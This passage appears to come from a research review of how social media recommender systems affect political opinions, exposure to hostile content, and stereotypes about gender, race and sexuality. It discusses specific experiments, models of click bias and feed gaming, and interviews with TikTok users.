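Someone clicking at random would watch about 12 percentage points more videos from the starting side with the slanted menu than with the balanced one. The gap is 25 points at the first choice, but it shrinks because one click on an opposing video tilts the next menu the other way. With the slanted menu, the chance of watching a video from the starting side is 75% at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, which averages 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced menu.

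The slanted menu shifted liberals' viewing by 6 points and conservatives' by 12, which is as much as it would have shifted the viewing of someone clicking at random. Preferences also mattered, since both groups picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict. The experiment could measure both effects within the same half-hour.

The slanted menu barely changed participants' opinions. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after watching, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one study of the minimum wage, where opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

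A weak questionnaire does not explain these results, because the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 and did detect an effect on moderates from the starting video, which participants could not choose. In the fourth study, the researchers removed choice and assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, again without much effect. They had to construct those sequences because YouTube's own recommendations did not grow more extreme. This fits the results from counterfactual bots.

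Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the study provides little evidence about what years of slanted recommendations might do. It also concerned policies that many Americans already had opinions about. Liu and colleagues note that views on less prominent issues may be easier to change. Those views could include a teenager's ideas about what women want from men.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

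An experiment can also change the information the software has about people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Its use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

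Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. If a site's recommender wrongly predicts that Nadia dislikes football and shows her only one match clip a month, her reaction to that clip is too little evidence to correct the prediction. Showing her ten clips in a night would provide more evidence, and the sleep campaign did much the same with celebrities. Users responded well, and the recommender then gave more weight to related videos.

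If this explanation is right, celebrity videos were missing from people's records because of earlier recommendations, which also led to some of the follows on X. The campaign would then have caused the extra viewing by uncovering a taste that users already had.

The campaign could also have created the taste, or got people into the habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues used logs of what the platform recommended afterwards to argue for their explanation, but only the boosted videos were assigned by lottery. A more direct test would boost the videos for everyone in the experiment but let the software learn from the reactions of only a random half. If use stayed high only in that half, retraining would be the cause.

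### Experiments closer to gender and race

None of the experiments described so far measured stereotypes about gender or race. They measured film viewing on MovieLens, use of an app in the sleep campaign, and political opinions in the X, Meta and YouTube-style experiments. No published experiment appears to have randomised people's everyday feeds for weeks and then measured what they believed about women, men or a racial group, although a few come close in some respects.

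In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied hostility towards India's Muslim minority on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced personalised recommendations with randomly picked posts for 2 million users and left them unchanged for 6 million others. To identify attacks on Muslims, Kalra counted posts that software classed as both political and abusive. Users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer of these "toxic" posts in a month than those with personalised recommendations.

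Much of that fall came from people using the app less. Those with the usual feed viewed 247 posts a month, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. Those with random posts viewed about 212, of which about 14 (6.5%) were toxic. With random posts, users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, but those who had seen the fewest saw 13 a month instead of 10. Personalisation therefore showed some people more anti-Muslim posts than a random feed would have, and others fewer.

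People given the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share each one they viewed. A survey of over 8,000 users, which could have detected a change of 5 percentage points, found no difference in political attitudes. Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed and that people seek out what they like when the feed stops showing it.

The X results are a reason to be cautious about calling users' tastes "fixed". Kalra's users also had a personalised feed before the experiment, so it too tested the effect of turning an algorithm off. Earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that persisted afterwards. The rise in sharing per view is also harder to interpret than the other figures, because random assignment did not determine which posts people looked for.

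In *The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues ran a three-week randomised experiment in 2023 with about 400,000 users of an Asian short-video platform. For some users, the software used their gender when ranking the comments under videos. For the others, it used only their past behaviour and features of the comments.

With the gender-aware ranking, people spent 1.0% longer reading comments. Women became 2.6% more likely to post a comment and men 3.5% less likely. Women had been 25% less likely than men to comment, so the change would reduce that gap to about 20%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the different responses to women seeking community and men wanting to stand out. This explanation is itself a generalisation about men and women, and random assignment shows only that the effects differed, not why.

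The experiment did not measure whether the ranking stereotyped anyone. That would require checking whether the ranking showed each woman comments closer to the average for women than her own past activity justified. An increase in the number of women commenting could be welcome even if the ranking did stereotype them.

Two other experiments measured attitudes towards women directly, but tested a single post instead of a feed. In one, reported by ZME Science, researchers showed young men an invented post by a "manfluencer", an influencer who promotes manosphere ideas, claiming that women were "taking over leading positions in society". Men who saw it reported more mistrust of women, especially if they had felt romantically rejected. In the other, the researchers showed Swedish men either a similar post or a neutral one.

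The same research, reported in *Rejected and radicalized?* (Dolan, 2025), found that men who followed more manfluencers were more likely to dehumanise women. This correlation is ambiguous in the same ways as the Lean In survey. The experiments strengthen one explanation, since manfluencers' posts can evidently influence men to some degree. But they cannot show how often a recommender shows men these posts, or what happens to men who would normally scroll past them.

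Stray and colleagues tested stereotypes about political parties in people's everyday feeds. Their browser extension changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. For 1,391 of the 9,386 participants, it replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as one in which a liberal took a typically conservative position.

Across all five ranking methods, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The stereotype-defying posts had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant on its own. People who saw these posts also reported worse experiences on the platforms. The study measured feelings about the parties rather than stereotypes, and either could change without the other.

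Feeds might also affect what people think others believe. An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky found that ranking posts by engagement left users with a less accurate perception of social norms than other feeds did, according to Northwestern University (2026). The posts in this experiment were also political. An equivalent study of gender could ask participants how many men they think would agree that men are better suited to lead.

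### Volunteers, time and spillover

Volunteers may differ from other users in ways that matter for stereotypes. For example, men whose feeds are full of manosphere videos may be less willing than most users to let researchers change what they see. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on phones. Fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which supports the comparison between them but does not show that the participants were typical users. Kalra did not have to rely on volunteers because the platform's terms of service allowed it to include users without recruiting them.

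Six months is probably long enough for people to get used to a new feed, since Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months. Beliefs about men and women may take much longer to change, because people start acquiring them in childhood and hear them from many sources besides a feed. A short experiment could therefore miss an effect that builds up over years. It could also find an effect that fades within days.

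Spillover between users can also bias these experiments. Comparing the groups assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else, but users of a social network see each other's posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that hid toxic content from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, after which their own posts became less toxic. Their friends in a control group would then also see less toxic content, so the difference between the groups would understate the effect.

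A recommender can spread the effect of a change from one experimental group to the other, even if no one in the experiment knows anyone else. Suppose a site randomly shows half its women more football and many of them like it. Collaborative filtering may then start recommending football to women in the other half who have similar records. The two groups' feeds grow alike, so the change seems to have had little effect even though it worked. To prevent this, the site could train two copies of the recommender, each on one group's data.

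Kalra's experiment limited spillover by changing the feeds of only 1% of the platform's users, on a site where recommendations depended little on social ties. But with so few people affected, creators had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators who relied on hostile or stereotyped videos might lose viewers and change their content, or move to another platform and bring their audience with them. In Kalra's survey, the users who had seen the most toxic posts said they were spending more time on other apps.

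## What users say they want, and how feeds affect self-image

Randomised experiments can show that a feed changed what people clicked, but not whether they wanted what they clicked. Someone may watch a video of a street fight to the end out of reflex and later wish the site had shown something else. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses the word "tolerance" for engaging with content one doesn't really want, and notes that earlier research had not examined it systematically. Some researchers have therefore asked people directly what they want, although the answers can mislead in other ways.

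### Quick clicks and considered ones

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied how the speed of a choice affects prejudice. Much research finds that people favour their own group more when they decide quickly and automatically than when they deliberate. If so, software that learns from quick clicks will pick up more prejudice than the same users would show if they thought first. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more generally that records of user behaviour over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

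In the model that Agan and colleagues use, $u$ is how much a user would value a post on reflection. The variable $g$ is 1 if someone from another group wrote the post and 0 if someone from the user's own group did. The chance of a click is:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

The bias, $b$, is larger for quick choices. Suppose $u$ is 1, and $b$ is 0.1 for a considered choice and 0.4 for a quick one. The user then has a 73% chance of clicking a post from their own group. For a post from another group, the chance is 71% if the choice is considered and 65% if it is quick.

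The formula gives the wrong result for posts that people will probably skip. For those posts $u$ is negative, so the bias moves it towards zero and makes a click more likely. At $u = -2$ and a bias of 0.4, the chance of a click is 12% for a post from the user's own group and 23% for one from another group. This matters because people skip most of what they see. Subtracting the bias from $u$ instead of multiplying would fix this, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the formula.

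For convenience, Agan and colleagues call the considered choice the user's preference, though they accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Considered choices can be prejudiced too, but the model is about the extra prejudice that comes from choosing quickly.

### From a small gap to a lopsided ranking

Software uses the average click rate of similar posts to predict how many people will click a new one. This can spread a bias to posts that nobody was biased against. Suppose users click 20% of sports posts, whoever wrote them. They also click 20% of political posts by their own group, but only 10% of political posts by another group. If the software records the writer's group but not the topic, and the two topics are equally common, it will predict a click rate of 20% for the first group's posts and 15% for the other's. The other group's sports posts then drop in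 the ranking along with its political ones. Bias can spread between users in the same way, because the software pools their clicks.

Averaging can also sharpen a small difference. Agan and colleagues show this with a simple linear equation for a post's click rate:

$$c = 0.5 + 0.01\,o + x + z$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the post comes from the user's own group, which adds one percentage point. Features the software records, such as length, contribute $x$, and everything it does not record contributes $z$. In the example, the standard deviation is 1 point for $x$ and 5 points for $z$. The software can't predict $z$, so its predictions leave it out.

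| | Actual click rates | The software's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the groups | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard deviation within a group | 5.1 points | 1 point |
| Chance that a random own-group post outranks a random post from the other group | 56% | 76% |

A gap that would barely affect a ranking by actual clicks has a large effect on a ranking by predicted clicks, because the average gap is the same but predicted clicks vary much less for other reasons.

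Agan and colleagues add that bias is easier to detect in the predictions than in the clicks. When they simulated samples of 500 posts, a test for a difference between the groups gave an average p-value of 0.122 on the clicks and 0.015 on the predictions. The lower p-value is less useful than it sounds, because the software estimates the gap from the same noisy clicks and applies any error to a whole group, so a gap that arose by chance looks just as precise as a real one. If the true gap were zero, a test on the predictions for 1,000 posts would still find a "significant" difference about 70% of the time. The software would still rank posts by that gap, even though no user was biased.

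### Choosing films against the clock

To test the model, Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from 42 and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned recommender's name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

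The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to match the racial mix of the US population. The second had 753, all white men. The researchers trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for participants whose choices they had left out of the training data. The table shows how much the participants and the recommenders favoured films recommended by someone from the participant's own group.

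| | Extra chance of choosing the film | Extra places in the software's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unrushed | 0.9 points | 1.0 |
| Experiment 1, rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2, unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 |

The first experiment supports the theory. Rushing increased people's favouritism by a statistically significant 2.1 points, and the software trained on rushed choices was also more biased. The 2.1-point figure comes from the paper's regression. The paper's text reports a slightly larger effect without rushing (1.4 points) than the regression does, which would make the increase smaller.

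The second experiment does not support the claim about people. Participants' preference for their own group was not clearly different from zero in either condition, and it was smaller when they were rushed. The software still favoured their own group, and did so more after training on the rushed choices. Agan and colleagues present this as bias visible in an algorithm but not in its data. It could also be a chance pattern in the choices that the software turned into a ranking.

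A third experiment shows that a ranking can lead to choices that look clearly biased even when it was trained on the choices of people who showed no clear favouritism. A new sample of white men, all of them rushed, saw the films either in random order or in an order chosen by software trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. Those who saw the random order were 0.8 points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone of their own group, while those who saw the software's order were 4.3 points more likely. Because participants were randomly assigned to an order, the 3.5-point difference is the effect of the ranking.

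### Friends' posts on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then compared two of Facebook's recommenders. News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly scroll past quickly, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 Americans reported more care and effort when adding a friend than when reacting to a post, with a difference of 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

For the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens in video interviews. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each feed and the apparent race of each person who posted. Participants rated the posts made by people from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). In a similar audit of friend suggestions, 436 of them rated how familiar they were with each suggested person. The team repeated the study with 200 people in India, defining groups by religion (Hindu or Muslim) instead of race.

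| | Extra places for the user's own group, at equal ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, US | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.60 |
| Friend suggestions, US | −0.24 | −0.66 to 0.19 |
| News Feed, India | 1.11 | 0.33 to 1.89 |
| Friend suggestions, India | About 0.2 | Up to 0.84 |

A difference of one place out of 60 is small, but so was the effect of stated interest. In the US, a post that the user wanted to see one standard deviation more than average ranked only 1.7 places higher. Having a writer of the user's own race moved a post up about 70% as far. Participants were about equally interested in posts by writers of their own race and posts by other writers, so stated interest does not explain the difference in ranking.

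Participants may have hidden a preference for their own group because it is embarrassing to admit. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned it. To even out their ratings deliberately, people would also have had to keep track of them over dozens of posts. These are good answers, but a third is less convincing. The researchers argue that embarrassment should have distorted the ratings of friend suggestions, where they found no bias. But those ratings were about familiarity, and there is nothing embarrassing about not knowing someone.

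The familiarity question also weakens the comparison between the two recommenders. People may know someone well without wanting to be friends on Facebook, so the audit did not check friend suggestions against what users wanted. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in many ways besides how quickly users choose. News Feed, for instance, might favour close friends, who are often of the same race. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded posts from relatives, but that check did not exclude close friends outside the family. The audit is good evidence that News Feed's ranking departed from users' stated interest along racial and religious lines, but weaker evidence that quick clicks were the reason.

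Agan and colleagues also suggest that users add their own bias to Facebook's. People of the participants' own race wrote 44.7% of the posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9% of the ten posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on. But they also wrote 60.1% of all the personal posts in the audit and, based on the paper's totals, about 63% of the personal posts among the first ten. Compared with those shares, participants' reactions show no extra favouritism. The first two percentages may be lower because their totals include posts by companies, and the figure for reactions comes from only 102 people.

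The audits measured favouritism towards one's own group, not stereotypes about what a group is like. A similar study of stereotypes could ask women to rate how much they wanted to see each video in their feeds, then check whether the feeds ranked make-up videos above football videos they wanted to see just as much.

### Using answers to correct clicks

A platform could survey a small sample of users to find which kinds of posts get fewer clicks than people's stated interest would suggest, then rank those posts higher for everyone. Agan and colleagues point out that this works without any data on race or religion. If the software can disadvantage a group, its data must contain traces of group membership, and the correction can use the same traces.

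They also propose a method that needs no ratings, only two kinds of behaviour that differ in how much thought people give them. Suppose bias lowers the rate of likes on another group's posts by 6 points and the rate of comments by 2. The platform can't observe either effect directly, but after putting the two behaviours on a common scale, it can see that likes are 4 points lower than comments. It could then try to work out how people would behave if they thought even harder.

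A 4-point difference between likes and comments could come from biases of 4 and 0 points, or of 10 and 6, so the platform needs outside information about at least one of the two biases. People may also save comments for close friends, so the difference may have nothing to do with haste.

### A less gendered list that women liked less

People's stated preferences are not always less stereotyped than their clicks, so correcting a recommender towards those preferences may not reduce stereotyping. *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025), a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), tested whether people like recommendations with less gender bias. An earlier experiment with 200 college students found that they preferred the biased recommender, but the two recommenders it compared also differed in other ways.

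Krause and colleagues used 100 adult education courses, from yoga to leadership training. Their training data came from 284 people who had repeatedly picked one course out of four. A class on baking a vegan Black Forest cake, for example, appealed to 38% of the women who saw it and 9% of the men. The standard recommender learned from these choices without using anyone's gender. The debiased one added a term to each score:

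$$\text{score} = u_i \cdot v_j + c_j + d_{j,\,\text{gender}}$$

The first two terms represent how well course $j$ matches person $i$ and how popular the course is overall. The last term, $d$, is the course's extra appeal to women or to men. The software learns all three terms, which requires data on gender, then drops $d$ when it makes recommendations. Dropping $d$ reduced the average difference between a course's rank for women and its rank for men from 3.8 places to 1.4, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting past choices.

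In the main experiment, 762 German speakers made ten choices each and then rated their top five recommendations from one of the two systems. Women rated the standard list significantly higher than the debiased one. Men showed no significant preference, though they leaned slightly towards the debiased list.

Half the participants had also read a short message with an explanation of gender bias and an assurance that their recommendations were free of it. The assurance was false for some of them, so the researchers could separate the effect of the message from that of the list. The message made no significant difference to the ratings.

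The women may have liked the more typical courses better. Or the standard recommender may have served them better because women made up 74% of the people in its training data. Krause and colleagues say they cannot tell whether gender or being in the majority explains the result. They suggest training one model mostly on women's choices and another mostly on men's. If men then preferred the standard list from the model trained mostly on men, being in the majority would be the more likely explanation.

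The women's ratings also don't show whether the standard list stereotyped them. Debiasing corrects a mistake if the list exaggerated a woman's preference for courses that mostly women pick, but it takes away courses she asked for if the list matched her own ten choices. Krause and colleagues measured the average gap between men and women, which does not distinguish these cases.

A platform that removes a stereotype its users share may therefore lose some of their goodwill, at least at first. Krause and colleagues worry that commercial platforms will choose to leave such stereotypes in place. They also cite earlier research on image searches for occupations, in which people rated stereotypical results more highly. The mix of men and women in the results also affected people's beliefs about who does those jobs, so results that people like can still mislead them. However, participants in the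 course study didn't have to spend their evenings taking a class, and they might choose differently if they did.

### Clicks as messages to the software

Even a carefully considered click may not mean that the user likes the item. People know that the software tracks what they do, and some click to change what it will show them next. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) found this in interviews with 40 users. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users*, and nearly 60% described deliberately curating their feeds.

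One person in that survey pressed like on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy whenever the feed got too dark. Another watched every video in the "correct" category to the end, including dull ones. Others hid an interest. A hiker followed no hiking accounts, and someone with a strong interest in religion preferred to pursue it somewhere "less frivolous than tik tok".

Haupt and colleagues model this as a game. The platform first commits to a rule for turning a user's early behaviour into recommendations. A new user then decides what to watch during a trial period, knowing that these choices will affect later recommendations. In an invented example, the platform shows Nadia a comedy clip, which nearly everyone likes, and a women's football clip, which few people like. She values each comedy video at 1 and each football video at 2. After the trial, the platform will show her ten videos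 of one kind.

| In the trial, Nadia watches | Enjoyment now | Chance of getting football later | Expected enjoyment later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clips | 3 | 50% | 15 | 18 |
| Only the football | 2 | 90% | 19 | 21 |

Nadia would have enjoyed a comedy clip, but she skips it because watching it would make her look like everybody else. From the site's records, she seems to dislike comedy.

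Haupt and colleagues prove that users in such a game exaggerate their differences from people with other tastes. Users with minority tastes may avoid popular content altogether, and may watch items typical of their group that they don't like. One user's strategy can also hurt others with the same tastes. If most football fans skip comedy, a fan who watches it looks less like a football fan to the platform. This happens even though the platform in the model has the same goal as its users.

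The groups in this model are defined by taste, but the same thing could happen with gender. If women who like football avoid make-up videos because they fear their feed will fill up with them, and men who like make-up avoid football videos for the same reason, the records will contain fewer people with mixed tastes than really exist. A recommender trained on those records will then be even less likely to recommend both to the same person.

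Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies. A platform could favour minority content when it is unsure about someone's tastes. It could start with videos that people will probably enjoy but that also reveal their tastes. Or it could promise not to learn anything from universally popular videos, which they call an automatic incognito mode. If Nadia believed that promise, she could watch the comedy clip without worrying that it would affect her recommendations.

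The survey respondents were paid online workers, who may think about algorithms more than most people do, and their saying that they curate their feeds doesn't show that curation works. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they could not get rid of. Nine tried to show TikTok that they weren't interested by swiping away quickly. Only two used the "Not Interested" button, which had usually worked better than skipping in the tests with cloned accounts. One person blamed a single search for five weeks of unwanted videos, and another blamed a friend who had borrowed the phone to look up a health problem.

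### Recognised by a feed, or confined by it

Several of these users felt that TikTok had typecast them. A young man told Vera and Ghosh he thought the app showed him sexually suggestive videos because he was male. He also got "sigma male" clips, which promote an ideal of the self-reliant loner, and felt pressure to conform to it. Another participant kept getting videos about "that girl", an ideal young woman who rises at five, drinks green juice and exercises for an hour. She could not get them out of her feed and deleted her account. Someone else was shown misogynistic remarks in videos criticising those remarks, since a reaction video usually replays the original.

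These interviews show that a recommendation can feel like a statement about the person who receives it. The researchers had looked for people who had received unwanted content, so the interviews can't establish how common such experiences are.

Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how they thought the feed dealt with identity. Folk theories are explanations that people build from their own experience, without access to the software. Some participants believed that TikTok suppressed content connected with certain identities, and they changed how they used the app to resist this. Others felt that the feed fitted their identity too closely. Karizat and colleagues describe the result as co-production, because users influence the feed and the feed influences how they understand identity. This resembles Hacking's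 looping effect, except that TikTok users can only guess at the category they are reacting to.

Users can also welcome being recognised. Simpson and Semaan (2021), in *For You, or For"You"?*, interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that TikTok's feed affirmed their identities in some ways and violated them in others. Participants felt that one stray click could significantly change their feed, and Simpson told the University of Colorado Boulder that people "have to be constantly vigilant". The 19 Latinx users interviewed for *We’re not all construction workers* (2024) had worked to build feeds that reflected their identities positively, but stereotypes and violent videos interrupted them. Creators can feel confined too. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, a study of Black femme creators, concludes that platforms push them into a few limiting narratives about Black women.

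A feed can identify someone's group correctly and still stereotype them. A Latina viewer may enjoy videos by other Latinas but be tired of jokes about construction workers. If software treats "Latinx content" as one category, liking those videos could bring her more of the jokes.

### "It knew before I did"

For a 2026 study, Justin Ellis and colleagues interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults, aged 18 to 60, in two Australian cities. Several said that the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did, according to the University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026). Their feeds had quickly filled with LGBTQ+ content after a few likes or follows, or after they lingered on certain videos.

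Some participants found this validating, and it let them explore their identity in private. Out's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) describes a 25-year-old lesbian who explored hers by scrolling on an anonymous profile without posting. Others found it frightening, particularly when the videos appeared on a bus or in a café where strangers could see the screen. Ellis calls this "algorithmic outing". Participants asked for clearer consent and a quick way to leave sensitive content. Some already censored their browsing in public, which is another reason a person's clicks may not reflect what they want.

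It is hard to say whether TikTok's software detected someone's sexuality before they recognised it themselves. The software may have picked up an interest the person had not yet put into words. The videos may also have given them words and examples that helped them reach a conclusion sooner, or one they would not otherwise have reached. People who look back after coming out may also remember the videos that fit the story and forget the rest. In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad objects that popular accounts of TikTok revealing someone's sexuality emphasise the technology and leave out the many other things involved.

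Interviews with LGBTQ+ adults also leave out people whose feeds showed them a lot of LGBTQ+ videos but who did not later come out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 80 will later come out. The feed shows a lot of LGBTQ+ videos to 60 of those 80 and to 138 of the other 920. If a researcher interviews the 80, three-quarters can truthfully say that they saw many such videos before they came out. Yet of the 198 people who got such a feed, only 60, or 30%, later came out. The other 138, who were not interviewed, may have enjoyed the videos, ignored them or spent some time wondering about themselves.

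Asking people more carefully would not solve every problem. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people may misreport what they want and that the wording of a question can affect their answers. Even true answers may not show where a taste came from. For example, the women in World 3 would sincerely say they like make-up, although last year's feed created that taste.

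People are much better placed to report what they meant by a click, whether they regret it, and what they avoid watching on a crowded bus. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) cite the argument that subjective accounts are not inferior to objective measures, because people act on what they believe. The young man who was shown suggestive videos may be wrong that TikTok chose them because he is male, since they may be popular with everyone. Researchers could test his theory with cloned accounts that list different genders, but the test would not show that he felt pushed to conform, or that the videos made him uncomfortable because he couldn't tell whether the people in them were adults.
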